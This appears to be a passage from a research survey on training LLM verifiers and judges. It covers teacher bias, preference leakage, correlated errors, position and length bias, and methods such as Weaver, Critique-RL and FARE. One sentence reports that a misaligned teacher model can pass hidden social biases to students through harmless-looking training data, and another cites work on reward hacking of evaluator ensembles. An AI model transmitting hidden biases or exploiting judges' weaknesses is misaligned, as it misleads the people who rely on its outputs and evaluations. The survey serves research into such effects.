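| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B, mixed | 33.5% | 53.6% |
| AGDe-Judge with Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 60.8% |

AGDe-Judge more than doubled the OffsetBias score of a student taught by GPT-4, but the best version still chose GPT-4's flawed answer 61% of the time. Rewriting the feedback helped more than filtering the labels. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the assistant, the student scored 33.5% with rewriting alone and 27.4% with filtering alone. The full method, which combines both, dropped to 32.0% when the assistant rephrased the feedback without first listing flaws.

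A developer could get much of this improvement by replacing the teacher. The student trained on Qwen's data alone reached 36.0%, only 1.3 points below AGDe-Judge with Qwen as the assistant. AGDe-Judge has a clearer advantage on ordinary comparisons, where it keeps GPT-4's better judgement. The 39.1% may also overstate the method's performance, because Liu and colleagues compared thresholds on the same tests they used for their reported results. Thresholds of 0 and 10 gave 27.7% and 23.9%.

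### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a generator that learned from one of the judge's relatives. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, study this effect for three kinds of relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the generator's training data:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its outputs.
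- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

A distilled verifier inherits biases from its teacher. If a developer uses one teacher to train both a verifier and a generator, the verifier may favour the generator's answers because both models learned the teacher's style.

Li, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the small ones' answers to new questions. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and let $A_{ij}$ be the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The preference leakage score is

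$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii} - A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj} - A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right].$$

If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral-7B students and 27.9% with larger Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, which could mean that neither judge was biased or that both had the same bias, because the score measures only how two judges differ. The score also uses no human labels, so it doesn't show which judge is more accurate.

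The effect weakened as the relationship became more distant:

| Relationship between judge and data writer | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

The leakage score also depended on how the generator learned. It was 23.6% with supervised fine-tuning, 5.2% with direct preference optimization, and −2.7% with a few examples in the prompt. The score rose with the share of training data that came from the related model, with no clear safe level. It was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on programming and writing. The smallest students had the highest scores, perhaps because they learn little beyond repeated features such as format. If small verifiers learn in the same way, they may be especially prone to copying a teacher's style preferences, but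 this experiment tested only generators.

The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, but a small text classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students' styles were recognisable. When Li, Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising the format brought it to 9.8%. Students can also take on less visible traits. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a misaligned teacher can pass on social biases through training data that looks harmless.

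### Why a test on the teacher's labels flatters the student

Developers sometimes test a student by how often it agrees with its teacher. Suppose the teacher is right about 85% of answers and the student agrees with it 90% of the time, whether or not the teacher is right. On yes-or-no verdicts, the student is right when it agrees with a correct teacher or disagrees with a mistaken one, so its true accuracy is

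$$0.85 \times 0.9 + 0.15 \times 0.1 = 0.78.$$

The student scores 90% on the test but is right only 78% of the time, because the test uses the teacher's labels and counts every mistake the student copied as correct. It also penalises a student for correcting its teacher, so one that was right 95% of the time could score at most 90% on these labels.

In Zheng and colleagues' two tests, VeriFastScore beat GPT-4.1 on automatic labels like those it had learned from but trailed it on human labels. Mistakes copied from its training labels may partly explain this, though the tests differ in other ways.

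In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the effect for models in general by grading one model's answers against another's. The model used as the answer key overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Even unrelated models often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more mistakes in common.

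Checking the student with a model other than its teacher may not help much, because different models can make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Decider, an open model from Perplexity that rates answers against a rubric without giving reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol labelled some of Decider's training data, though Perplexity doesn't say how much. Rao and Callison-Burch gave 84 of Decider's most confident mistakes to three judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The judges repeated the mistake 86.5% of the time, compared with the 47.9% expected if they erred independently.

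Distillation may not be the cause of these shared mistakes, since the judges repeated even more of the confident mistakes made by Jev, a similar model whose training data is secret. Some of the mistakes are also debatable, because the human raters often disagreed with each other. Either way, using another language model to check the student's most confident verdicts would miss most of these disagreements with people.

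### Do other model families make different mistakes?

A verifier is most useful if it catches mistakes that the generator tends to make. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), 37 models checked one another's answers without special training as verifiers. They were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from a model in their own family or resembled the answers they would have written.

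A verifier can seem to favour its own work when its mistakes are just hard to spot. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching mistakes in its own proofs, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs, so difficulty may explain the result. *Verification Mirage* (2026) separates favouritism from difficulty. Six models judged the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, with the source of each answer hidden. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were, all six still accepted their own mistakes more often.

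When one model writes both the solutions and the critiques, a student that learns to miss the errors its teacher misses will tend to approve the teacher's own mistakes. This could affect methods such as GenRM, which used Gemini for both, though GenRM's reference solutions probably limited the problem.

Mixing model families is an obvious remedy, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that it helps less than expected. If two models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share that both accept is

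$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Gorbett and colleagues used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to get verdicts from 15 open models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

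A more accurate second judge can help more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first's. Under the formula, if each model accepts 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's acceptance rate to 15% would reduce that share to 6.8%.

Judges on a panel also tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families provide about as much information as two independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 judges amount to 2.6 independent votes, with an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Combining several teachers' labels would probably have similar limits. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, simply mixing GPT-4's data with GPT-3.5 Turbo's left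 nearly all of the bias in place.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared mistakes without labels. They ask two models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if both models accept both claims, they share a mistake. In the models' written verdicts, this method found between 30% and 78% of shared mistakes, depending on the test. It can't find the rest, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

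### Position and length

Judges that compare two answers often favour the one in a certain position, or the longer one. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, distinguish such biases from ordinary errors. A judge makes an ordinary error if it doesn't know the square root of 36, but shows a bias if it changes a correct verdict because the wrong answer was made longer. To measure bias, they test a judge on ordinary pairs, then give the worse answer an irrelevant advantage, such as extra length, and count how many correct verdicts become wrong.

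The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts that changed. JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus 2 were trained as judges largely on data from GPT-4. "Specific detail" means adding figures and technical terms, and "position" means moving the worse answer to first place.

| Judge | Length | Specific detail | Attractive formatting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 9.6 |
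| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.2 | 15.9 | 42.2 | 30.0 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 59.1 | 30.7 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Auto-J-13B | 73.8 | 75.1 | 61.9 | 15.5 |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 51.2 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 30.8 |

All three distilled judges were more easily swayed by length and detail than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no special training as a judge. Liu and colleagues saw a similar preference for detail in GPT-4's feedback. But the distilled judges use older base models, and Zhou and colleagues did not test GPT-4 itself, so we can't tell from the table how much of the bias came from the teacher.

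The position test also detects only a preference for the first answer, but some judges prefer the second. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same position in both orders for 795 pairs of summaries, and for 794 of them it was the second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no overall preference. A student could therefore learn opposite position biases from two teachers, and mixing their data might then help.

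The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair of answers in both orders. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to do this for the training data, and fine-tuned the student only on judgements that were right in both orders. It also balanced the data so that the better answer was longer as often as it was shorter. If the better answer were longer in 70% of the pairs, a student could be right 70% of the time by always picking the longer one. Balancing removes that shortcut overall, but length can still predict the label within a subject, for example if longer answers are usually better in mathematics and worse in chat. The resulting 32-billion-parameter judge scored 92.7 on RewardBench, compared with 86.7 for GPT-4o, but this score doesn't measure how much of either bias remained.

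Developers can also run a judge twice, swapping the order of the two answers, and call the result a tie if the verdicts differ. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that this raised one Gemini model's agreement with people by 4.7 points. On pairs designed to mislead a judge, the same method lowered every model's score by 3 to 13 points, because ties replaced some correct verdicts.

Zhou and colleagues tried to train the biases away. They had GPT-4o write wrong answers with an attractive feature, such as a confident tone or false precision, and used these to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of right verdicts that changed, averaged over 12 biases:

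| Training | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|
| None | 26.9% |
| Copying GPT-4o's critiques | 26.4% |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning on ordinary pairs | 20.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on the misleading pairs | 12.7% |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning on the misleading pairs | 10.8% |

Zhou and colleagues found that copying the teacher's critiques barely improved the judge by itself, even though the critiques covered the relevant biases. Most of the improvement came from rewarding correct verdicts on pairs where the attractive answer was wrong. However, they trained and tested the judge on the same kinds of bias, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds.

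### Which biases can a tool correct?

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that a mistake shared by all judges can't be detected from their scores without an outside reference or a further assumption about how they err. Code and search can supply such a reference when a bias leads the verifier to accept a false claim. Prometheus 2 may give a high score to an answer that says 0.110 is larger than 0.90, but comparing the numbers in code would expose the mistake. Search can be used to check an invented date or citation.

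A tool helps only if the student uses it, and a student that has learned to accept precise figures as correct may not check them.

A program can count words and enforce a length limit, but it can't determine whether an extra paragraph is worth reading. Detecting position bias requires no tool, only swapping the order of the answers and checking whether the verdict changes.

Calculations and searches can't settle which style is better. If two answers are equally accurate and a student prefers the one that sounds like its teacher, a search will support both. This may be one reason running code did not help Xu and colleagues' judges on chat. Checking for a bias in style therefore requires human judgments. Li, Sun and colleagues tested remedies on pairs with human labels, measuring how much more often a judge wrongly favoured a related model's answer than wrongly rejected it. Changing the prompt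 left this difference at about 18 points, while adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3.

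## Is a stronger teacher needed at all?

A verifier trained without a stronger teacher can't copy a teacher's biases. Strong teachers also cost money, and the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to use. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) add in *Critique-RL* that a supervisor's critiques often differ a lot from anything the student would write.

This mismatch matters because the student learns to continue the teacher's text, but when used it has to continue its own. Suppose, for illustration, that it departs from the teacher's way of checking in 2% of sentences. In a 50-sentence critique, it has a 64% chance of doing so at least once. Everything it writes after that follows text unlike its training data.

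Without a stronger teacher, training still requires a way to separate good critiques from bad ones. This can be done using known answers, agreement among several weak verifiers, or the effect of a critique on a revised answer.

### Weaver: estimating accuracy from agreement

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) combines 33 existing verifiers, most with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some only score answers, and others write out a verdict. A plain average weights inaccurate verifiers as heavily as accurate ones. Weights learned with a label for every answer beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points, but weights learned with labels for only 1% of the questions did far worse.

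Their method, Weaver, works out how far to trust each verifier from how often the verifiers agree. A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose half the answers are right, and each verifier $i$ has the same accuracy $a_i$ on right and wrong answers and errs independently of the others. Let $b_i = 2a_i - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Two verifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

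$$g_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j), \quad\text{which gives}\quad 2g_{ij} - 1 = b_i b_j.$$

With three verifiers, the unknowns can be separated:

$$b_1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2g_{12}-1)(2g_{13}-1)}{2g_{23}-1}}.$$

If the three pairs of verifiers agree on 74%, 58% and 56% of answers, then $b_1 = \sqrt{0.48 \times 0.16 / 0.12} = 0.8$, so the first verifier is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which uses no labels, gives 80% and 60% for the other two.

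Weaver fits all the pairs at once and allows a verifier to be better at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones. It then combines the verdicts with Bayes' rule. In the simplified case, a "yes" from the 90% verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 9, and a "no" divides them by 9. The factors for the other two are 4 and 1.5. If both weaker verifiers accept an answer and the best one rejects it, a majority vote would accept the answer, but the odds that it is right are 4 × 1.5 / 9, or a 40% chance.

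The square root could also be negative. Verifiers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would agree with each other exactly as often as the three above, so the method needs most of its verifiers to be better than chance. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ensured this by excluding scoring models that did no better than random choice on the benchmarks' training sets, a step that uses labels.

The assumption of independent errors is the larger worry, because verifiers that share a mistake look accurate. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of only 0.03 between verifiers' scores, which is hard to explain even if their errors are independent. By the formula above, two independent verifiers that are each right 80% of the time would have a correlation of 0.36, because both track the truth. They also found that adding verifiers helped less and less, which they attribute to shared biases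 on hard questions.

In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B answered each question in four benchmarks 100 times. The table shows how often the chosen answer was right on average.

| How the system chose | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver, default threshold set without labels | 79.0% |
| Weaver, labels for 1% of questions | 84.5% |
| Weaver, labels for 5% of questions | 87.5% |
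| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

So agreement among verifiers replaces much of the supervision, but not all of it. Using a few known answers to set the threshold at which a score counts as a "yes" raised accuracy by more than the verifiers' agreement had raised it over a majority vote. Another table in the paper reports 87.5% for Weaver with only 1% of the known answers. The learned weights may also matter less than the choice of verifiers. In a later experiment, a plain average of verifiers reached 85.3% and Weaver reached 87.9%, with most of the difference on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

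On GPQA, the best single scoring model chose correctly 58.4% of the time. Using five different scoring models together raised this to 64.1%, while averaging the best model's scores over five different prompts lowered it to 55.3%.

The verifiers in these tests were "weak" only in that they were unreliable, and several were as large as the generator. With an 8-billion-parameter generator and no larger verifiers, Weaver reached 70.0%. A majority vote reached 57.2% and a perfect verifier would have reached 97.4%, so small verifiers that agree with one another still left most of the gap between the two.

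### Distilling 33 verifiers into one

Running 33 models on every answer takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained ModernBERT-Large, a model with about 400 million parameters, to approximate Weaver. It reads a question and an answer and predicts Weaver's probability that the answer is right, without writing a critique. They report that it keeps 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy (98.7% in the abstract). The share of accuracy kept is a lenient measure, since a majority vote keeps 82%.

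The student is also a specialist. It trained on 80% of each benchmark and took its test on the remaining 20%. With less training data, its accuracy on GPQA fell quickly:

| Share of the benchmark used for training | Student's accuracy on GPQA |
|---|---|
| 5% | 42.6% |
| 20% | 52.7% |
| 50% | 63.1% |
| 80% | 71.8% |

The student trained on 5% of the data did worse on GPQA than a majority vote, which gets 47.4% without any verifier. A developer would therefore have to run all 33 verifiers on a large set of similar questions before the small model became useful. The paper describes the data split only as 80:20. If answers to the same question appeared in both parts, the student could have done well partly by remembering which final answers Weaver had scored highly.

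From the paper's figures, the student uses about 35 times less computation than Weaver. For 100 answers, Weaver takes 35.35 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) and the student takes 1.01, a cut of 97.1%. Beside these figures, the paper claims a cut of 99.97% and "more than three orders of magnitude". A figure caption in the same paper gives 97.3%.

Most of this would be consistent if the 1.01 exaFLOPs included generating the answers. The paper also states that the student adds only 0.57% to the compute used for generation, so the student itself would account for about 0.006 exaFLOPs, and the saving on verification alone would exceed 99.9%. Total compute, including generation, would still fall only 35-fold.

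### Critique-RL: rewarding verdicts and revisions

Weaver's student only gives a score. To learn to write critiques without a teacher, a model needs a reward for writing good ones. Xi and colleagues use an *actor*, which answers a question, and a *critic* built on the same base model. The critic comments on the answer and the actor revises it. They train only the critic.

The obvious reward is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It produced overcautious critics that rarely led the actor to abandon a right answer but also left many wrong answers uncorrected. A second reward gave 1 for a corrected answer and only 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right. Critics trained with it fixed more mistakes but also led the actor to abandon more right answers. Each reward made the critic better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other. The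 reward depends on what the actor does next, so it gives the critic only indirect information about whether its verdict was correct.

Critique-RL adds a direct reward. In its first stage, the critic earns 1 if its verdict matches the known answer. In its second stage, the reward is

$$r_{\text{revised}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{verdict}},$$

where each term is 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one. A penalty also keeps the critic close to its first-stage version. The table shows results on competition problems for an actor and critic with 3 billion parameters. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards only the revised answer.

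| Critic | Final answers right | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Fine-tuned on the starting critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Critique-RL, first stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Critique-RL, second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Critique-RL, both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |
| Both stages, carried out twice | 51.0% | 86.5% |

The second stage alone scores within a point of the full method, so including verdicts in the reward seems to matter more than having two stages. Wrong verdicts still lower accuracy. Telling the system which first answers were wrong raised final accuracy from 48.6% to 53.3%.

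Known answers supply the training signal here in place of a stronger teacher, both directly and through the revised answer. The critic did start from 6,000 critiques written by another model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but that model is no larger than the student. Xi and colleagues kept the critiques that led to a correct revision. Their main comparison includes no critic trained on a much stronger model's critiques, so it shows that reinforcement learning improves on a modest start, but not whether a strong teacher would have added anything.

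### Self-trained verification: the same model with the solution in view

GenRM and Mirror-Critique gave their critics a correct solution. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, do the same but use one model as both teacher and student, and only the teacher gets the reference solution. The reference solution makes flaws easier to find, because the model can compare two solutions instead of solving the problem.

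Their training method, *on-policy distillation*, avoids the mismatch between the teacher's text and the student's. The student writes its own critique $c$ of a solution $x$. At every token, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards those of the teacher, which reads the same partial critique along with the reference solution $h$:

$$\sum_t D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, c_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x, h, c_{<t})\big).$$

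Here $\pi$ is the student, $\pi^*$ is the teacher, and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The student therefore gets corrections at the points it actually reaches. The method also rewards the student for correct verdicts.

In the test, a Qwen3-8B verifier accepted each solution or rejected it with feedback, and a Qwen3-8B generator revised the rejected ones, for up to 20 rounds. "Hard" problems were ones Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, and the "hardest" were ones it failed in all 32 attempts. On hard mathematics problems, training the verifier raised final accuracy from 20.6% to 27.4%. On the hardest, training as much as doubled accuracy, to 5.5%.

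Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's critiques, the method behind GenRM and ThinkPRM, gave no gain. The comparison is useful because the teacher had the same information in both cases. Wu and Raghunathan attribute the result to the mismatch in text, but they don't claim that fine-tuning is worse in general, and it worked for those earlier verifiers. The tests also differ, since GenRM only had to choose among solutions, while this verifier has to write feedback that a generator can act on.

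Wu and Raghunathan also had a stronger model, GPT-5.2, grade the verifier's feedback and added the grades to the reward, but results hardly changed. However, they used GPT-5.2 in place of a grader that Shao and colleagues had trained for the job, and they had it only grade feedback, not write any for the student to learn from.

The largest gains came on science questions from a benchmark called SciKnowEval:

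| Generator and verifier | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, no verifier | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, no verifier | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The comparison with the larger models favors the small one, which could revise each answer up to 20 times while they had only one attempt. But the untrained verifier had the same number of rounds and gained almost nothing, so the training mattered.

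Better verdicts explain only part of the improvement. Wu and Raghunathan also ran the loop with perfect verdicts and varied only the feedback. On the hard mathematics problems, an untrained model's feedback added 5.2 points over only saying that the solution seemed wrong, and the trained verifier's feedback added another 3.2. Self-training also helped smaller verifiers. A self-trained verifier with 4 billion parameters led to 26.4% accuracy, close to the 27.4% for the one with 8 billion.

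They then trained the generator inside the loop. On the hard and hardest problems together, its accuracy on the first attempt, before any feedback, rose from 23.7% to 31.2%. Most of that gain did not need the trained verifier, because a generator that learned from its own untrained feedback reached 29.8%. The trained verifier made more difference after 20 rounds, when the generator trained with it reached 43.3%, compared with 39.4% for the one that learned from its own feedback.

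### FARE: 2.5 million known judgements

Self-trained verification needs a reference solution for every training problem. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) needed only the correct verdict for each example, which let them train on far more data. Their 2.5 million examples include comparisons of two answers, step-by-step checks, ratings, and right-or-wrong verdicts with or without a reference answer. About 1.4 million came from existing datasets. They made the rest by having 12 models answer questions with known answers and by inserting errors into correct requests to software tools.

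Their verifiers, called FARE, learn by repeated rejection sampling:

1. The current model writes four critiques for each example in a new batch of 50,000 or 250,000.
2. The team keeps one critique with the right verdict, chosen at random, and drops the example if there is none.
3. The model trains on these critiques, starting with the examples it found easiest.
4. The updated model critiques the next batch.

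The text always comes from a recent version of the student, so it differs little from what the student would write now. But if the filter allows four tries, a model guessing between two answers will be right at least once 94% of the time, since $1 - (1/2)^4 = 0.94$. On examples it can't judge, the model therefore trains mostly on critiques that were right by luck. Step-by-step checks are harder to pass by luck.

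The fairest measure of this training is the gain over each student's own starting point:

| Test | 20 billion: start | 20 billion: FARE | 8 billion: start | 8 billion: FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench (two answers) | 89.9 | 90.5 | 78.1 | 79.2 |
| PPE Correctness (two answers) | 71.7 | 74.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| JudgeBench (two answers) | 59.4 | 64.3 | 48.3 | 55.7 |
| ProcessBench (steps) | 73.9 | 84.4 | 38.3 | 63.5 |
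| When2Call (tool use) | 61.3 | 76.7 | 59.7 | 80.3 |

The gains are largest for checking steps and tool use. On ProcessBench, the larger FARE nearly matches GPT-5, which scores 84.6 with the same prompt. The gains on ordinary comparisons are modest, as we would expect if luck weakens the filter there, though the starting models may also have had more practice at that task.

### What a teacher still provides

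The smaller FARE model did have a stronger teacher at the start. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues found the finished version of Qwen3-8B hard to train further, so they began with the base model and first fine-tuned it on filtered critiques from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model four times as large. Some labels in the existing datasets they used also came from leading commercial models. Such labels can pass a teacher's preferences to a student even if the student writes every critique itself.

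Distillation also produced a better step checker of about the same size. GenPRM's 7-billion-parameter student scored 75.2 on ProcessBench with a single critique, compared with 63.5 for the smaller FARE model. GenPRM specialises in mathematics and started from a different model, so the teacher may not account for the whole difference.

A teacher is most useful when the student can hardly do the task. If a model wrote, say, one usable critique in 1,000 attempts and got eight attempts per example, reinforcement learning would have no success to reward on more than 99% of examples. Mirror-Critique needed its fine-tuning stage for this reason. For models that can already write critiques, a teacher may mainly save money. TIR-Judge's undistilled version often did better than its distilled one but cost about twice as much to train.

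### Where self-training stalls

Critique-RL, self-trained verification and FARE all rely on labels or solutions from outside the model. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) removed those too. They gave a model only a set of questions and had it answer them and judge its own answers. They then used direct preference optimization to train it to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

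Their questions were puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights", then Ben must be a knave and Ann a knight. The models mostly trained on puzzles with two or three people and took a test with two to eight. These are the results for Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
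| None | 31.0% |
| Own verdicts, one round | 40.7% |
| Own verdicts, with feedback and revision | 42.2% |
| Own verdicts, three rounds | 44.1% |
| Own verdicts, from easy puzzles to hard | 44.8% |
| True labels, one round | 46.6% |
| True labels, best result | 53.3% |

Self-training helped, but no version of it matched one round with true labels. Rounds after the first added little. The second raised accuracy to 43.3%, and the third raised it to 44.1% or lowered it, to 40.4% at worst, depending on how confident the model had to be in a verdict. When the second round used true labels instead, accuracy reached 53.2%. On the hardest puzzles, with six to eight people, using true labels in that round raised accuracy from 20.3% to 30.2%.

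Results also depended heavily on model size. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma reached 52.8% with feedback and revision, almost the 53.6% it reached with true labels.

A calculation with invented rates suggests why. Suppose a model accepts 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If it answers 60% of questions correctly, 72% of the answers it accepts are right. If it answers only 10% correctly, just 16% of the answers it accepts are right, so the model would train mostly on its own wrong answers.

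Qi and colleagues measured how well the models solved puzzles, so their results are only indirect evidence about verifiers. The results suggest that the methods above work without a stronger teacher largely because they use known answers. On problems that nobody can check, a model would have to rely on its own verdicts, which are least reliable on hard problems.

### Weak critics for a stronger model

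On such problems, the available critic may be weaker than the model it checks. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* tests whether critiques from a weaker critic can still help. It may be enough for the critic to point out a missing condition or a special case that needs checking, and leave the correction to the stronger model.

The first experiments involved no training. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, answered a question, a related model with 3.8 billion parameters wrote a critique, and Phi-4 revised its answer. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow the instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA.

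The GPQA gain looks larger over 16 attempts, where the share of questions with at least one right answer was 83.8% without critiques and 90.4% with them. But each revision is a second answer, so a fairer comparison gives both methods 16 answers from Phi-4. Eight attempts with a critique and revision reached 86.4%, still above the 83.8% without critiques. To benefit from this gain, a system would need a good verifier to pick out the right answer.

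Reusing critiques also helped. The IFEval figure was 88.5% when all 16 attempts at a question shared one randomly chosen critique, 90.8% when each attempt had its own, and 77.8% with none. Much of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on finding the flaw in a particular answer. Some of it may come from asking Phi-4 to try again, but the experiments didn't test revision without a critique.

Bad critiques make answers worse. The researchers took critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and reused them on other attempts at the same question. On GPQA, 68.2% of questions then had a right answer among four attempts, compared with 74.8% without any critique.

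The paper's training method, on-policy critique distillation (OPCD), is meant to help the strong model keep the improvement when there is no critic. It resembles Wu and Raghunathan's method, but the hint $h$ is the weak model's critique instead of a reference solution. The strong model writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards those it would give if it had read the critique. After each round, the weak model critiques the new answers.

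On IFEval, Phi-4's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The peak probably overstates the gain, because the test had only 121 questions and the peak is the best of ten results on that test.

OPCD supervises the strong model with a filter as well as the weak critic. The filter keeps a critique only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. Checking the answer requires a label or a program, so the filter can't run on problems too hard for anyone to check. The experiments don't show how much the strong model would have gained from the answer check alone, by training on its own correct answers without any critiques.

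## Do these verifiers improve the systems they check?

A verifier can choose among a generator's finished attempts, give it feedback while it works, or supply the reward in training. If the verifier chooses wrongly, the system returns a bad answer when it had a better one. Wrong feedback can spoil an attempt that was going well, and a wrong reward makes the generator more likely to repeat its mistake.

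### Choosing among a coding agent's attempts

Best-of-N raised accuracy in mathematics, where majority voting is often a strong baseline. Majority voting isn't an option for software agents, because two patches that fix the same bug can differ in every line.

OpenHands, which develops an open platform for coding agents, released a small verifier for this work in March 2026. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained it on about 38,000 real conversations, split into about 152,000 segments. Each segment runs from a user's request to the agent's report that it has finished.

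For only 6% of segments, the team knew whether developers had merged the resulting changes into the project. For 4%, it could calculate *code survival*, the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final merged version.

The teacher, OpenAI's o3, labelled every segment, including those with no known outcome. It read the segment and the user's next message, if there was one, and marked 24 features, such as whether the agent had misunderstood the request or skipped tests. It had no access to the outcomes. The student, built on Qwen3-4B, learned to predict these features for every segment, and the outcome where one was known. It gives scores without a written critique and takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 for o3.

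The table shows how well three versions did. AUC is the chance that a verifier scores a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Here a success means that all the agent's code survived. The last column comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. It covers the 148 problems on which some of eight attempts succeeded and others failed.

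| Training data | AUC on real use | Chosen attempt succeeded, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attempts only | 0.45 | 45.6% |
| Real use, code survival only | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Real use, code survival and o3's labels | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The critic trained only on benchmark attempts did not help on real work. Adding o3's labels improved the best version, but the labels did not help consistently. Critics that learned from them had AUCs of 0.51 and 0.54 with two other training targets based on code survival. When the target was whether developers merged the changes, adding the labels lowered AUC from 0.64 to 0.58. Code survival is also only a rough sign of quality, since a team can drop good code for other reasons.

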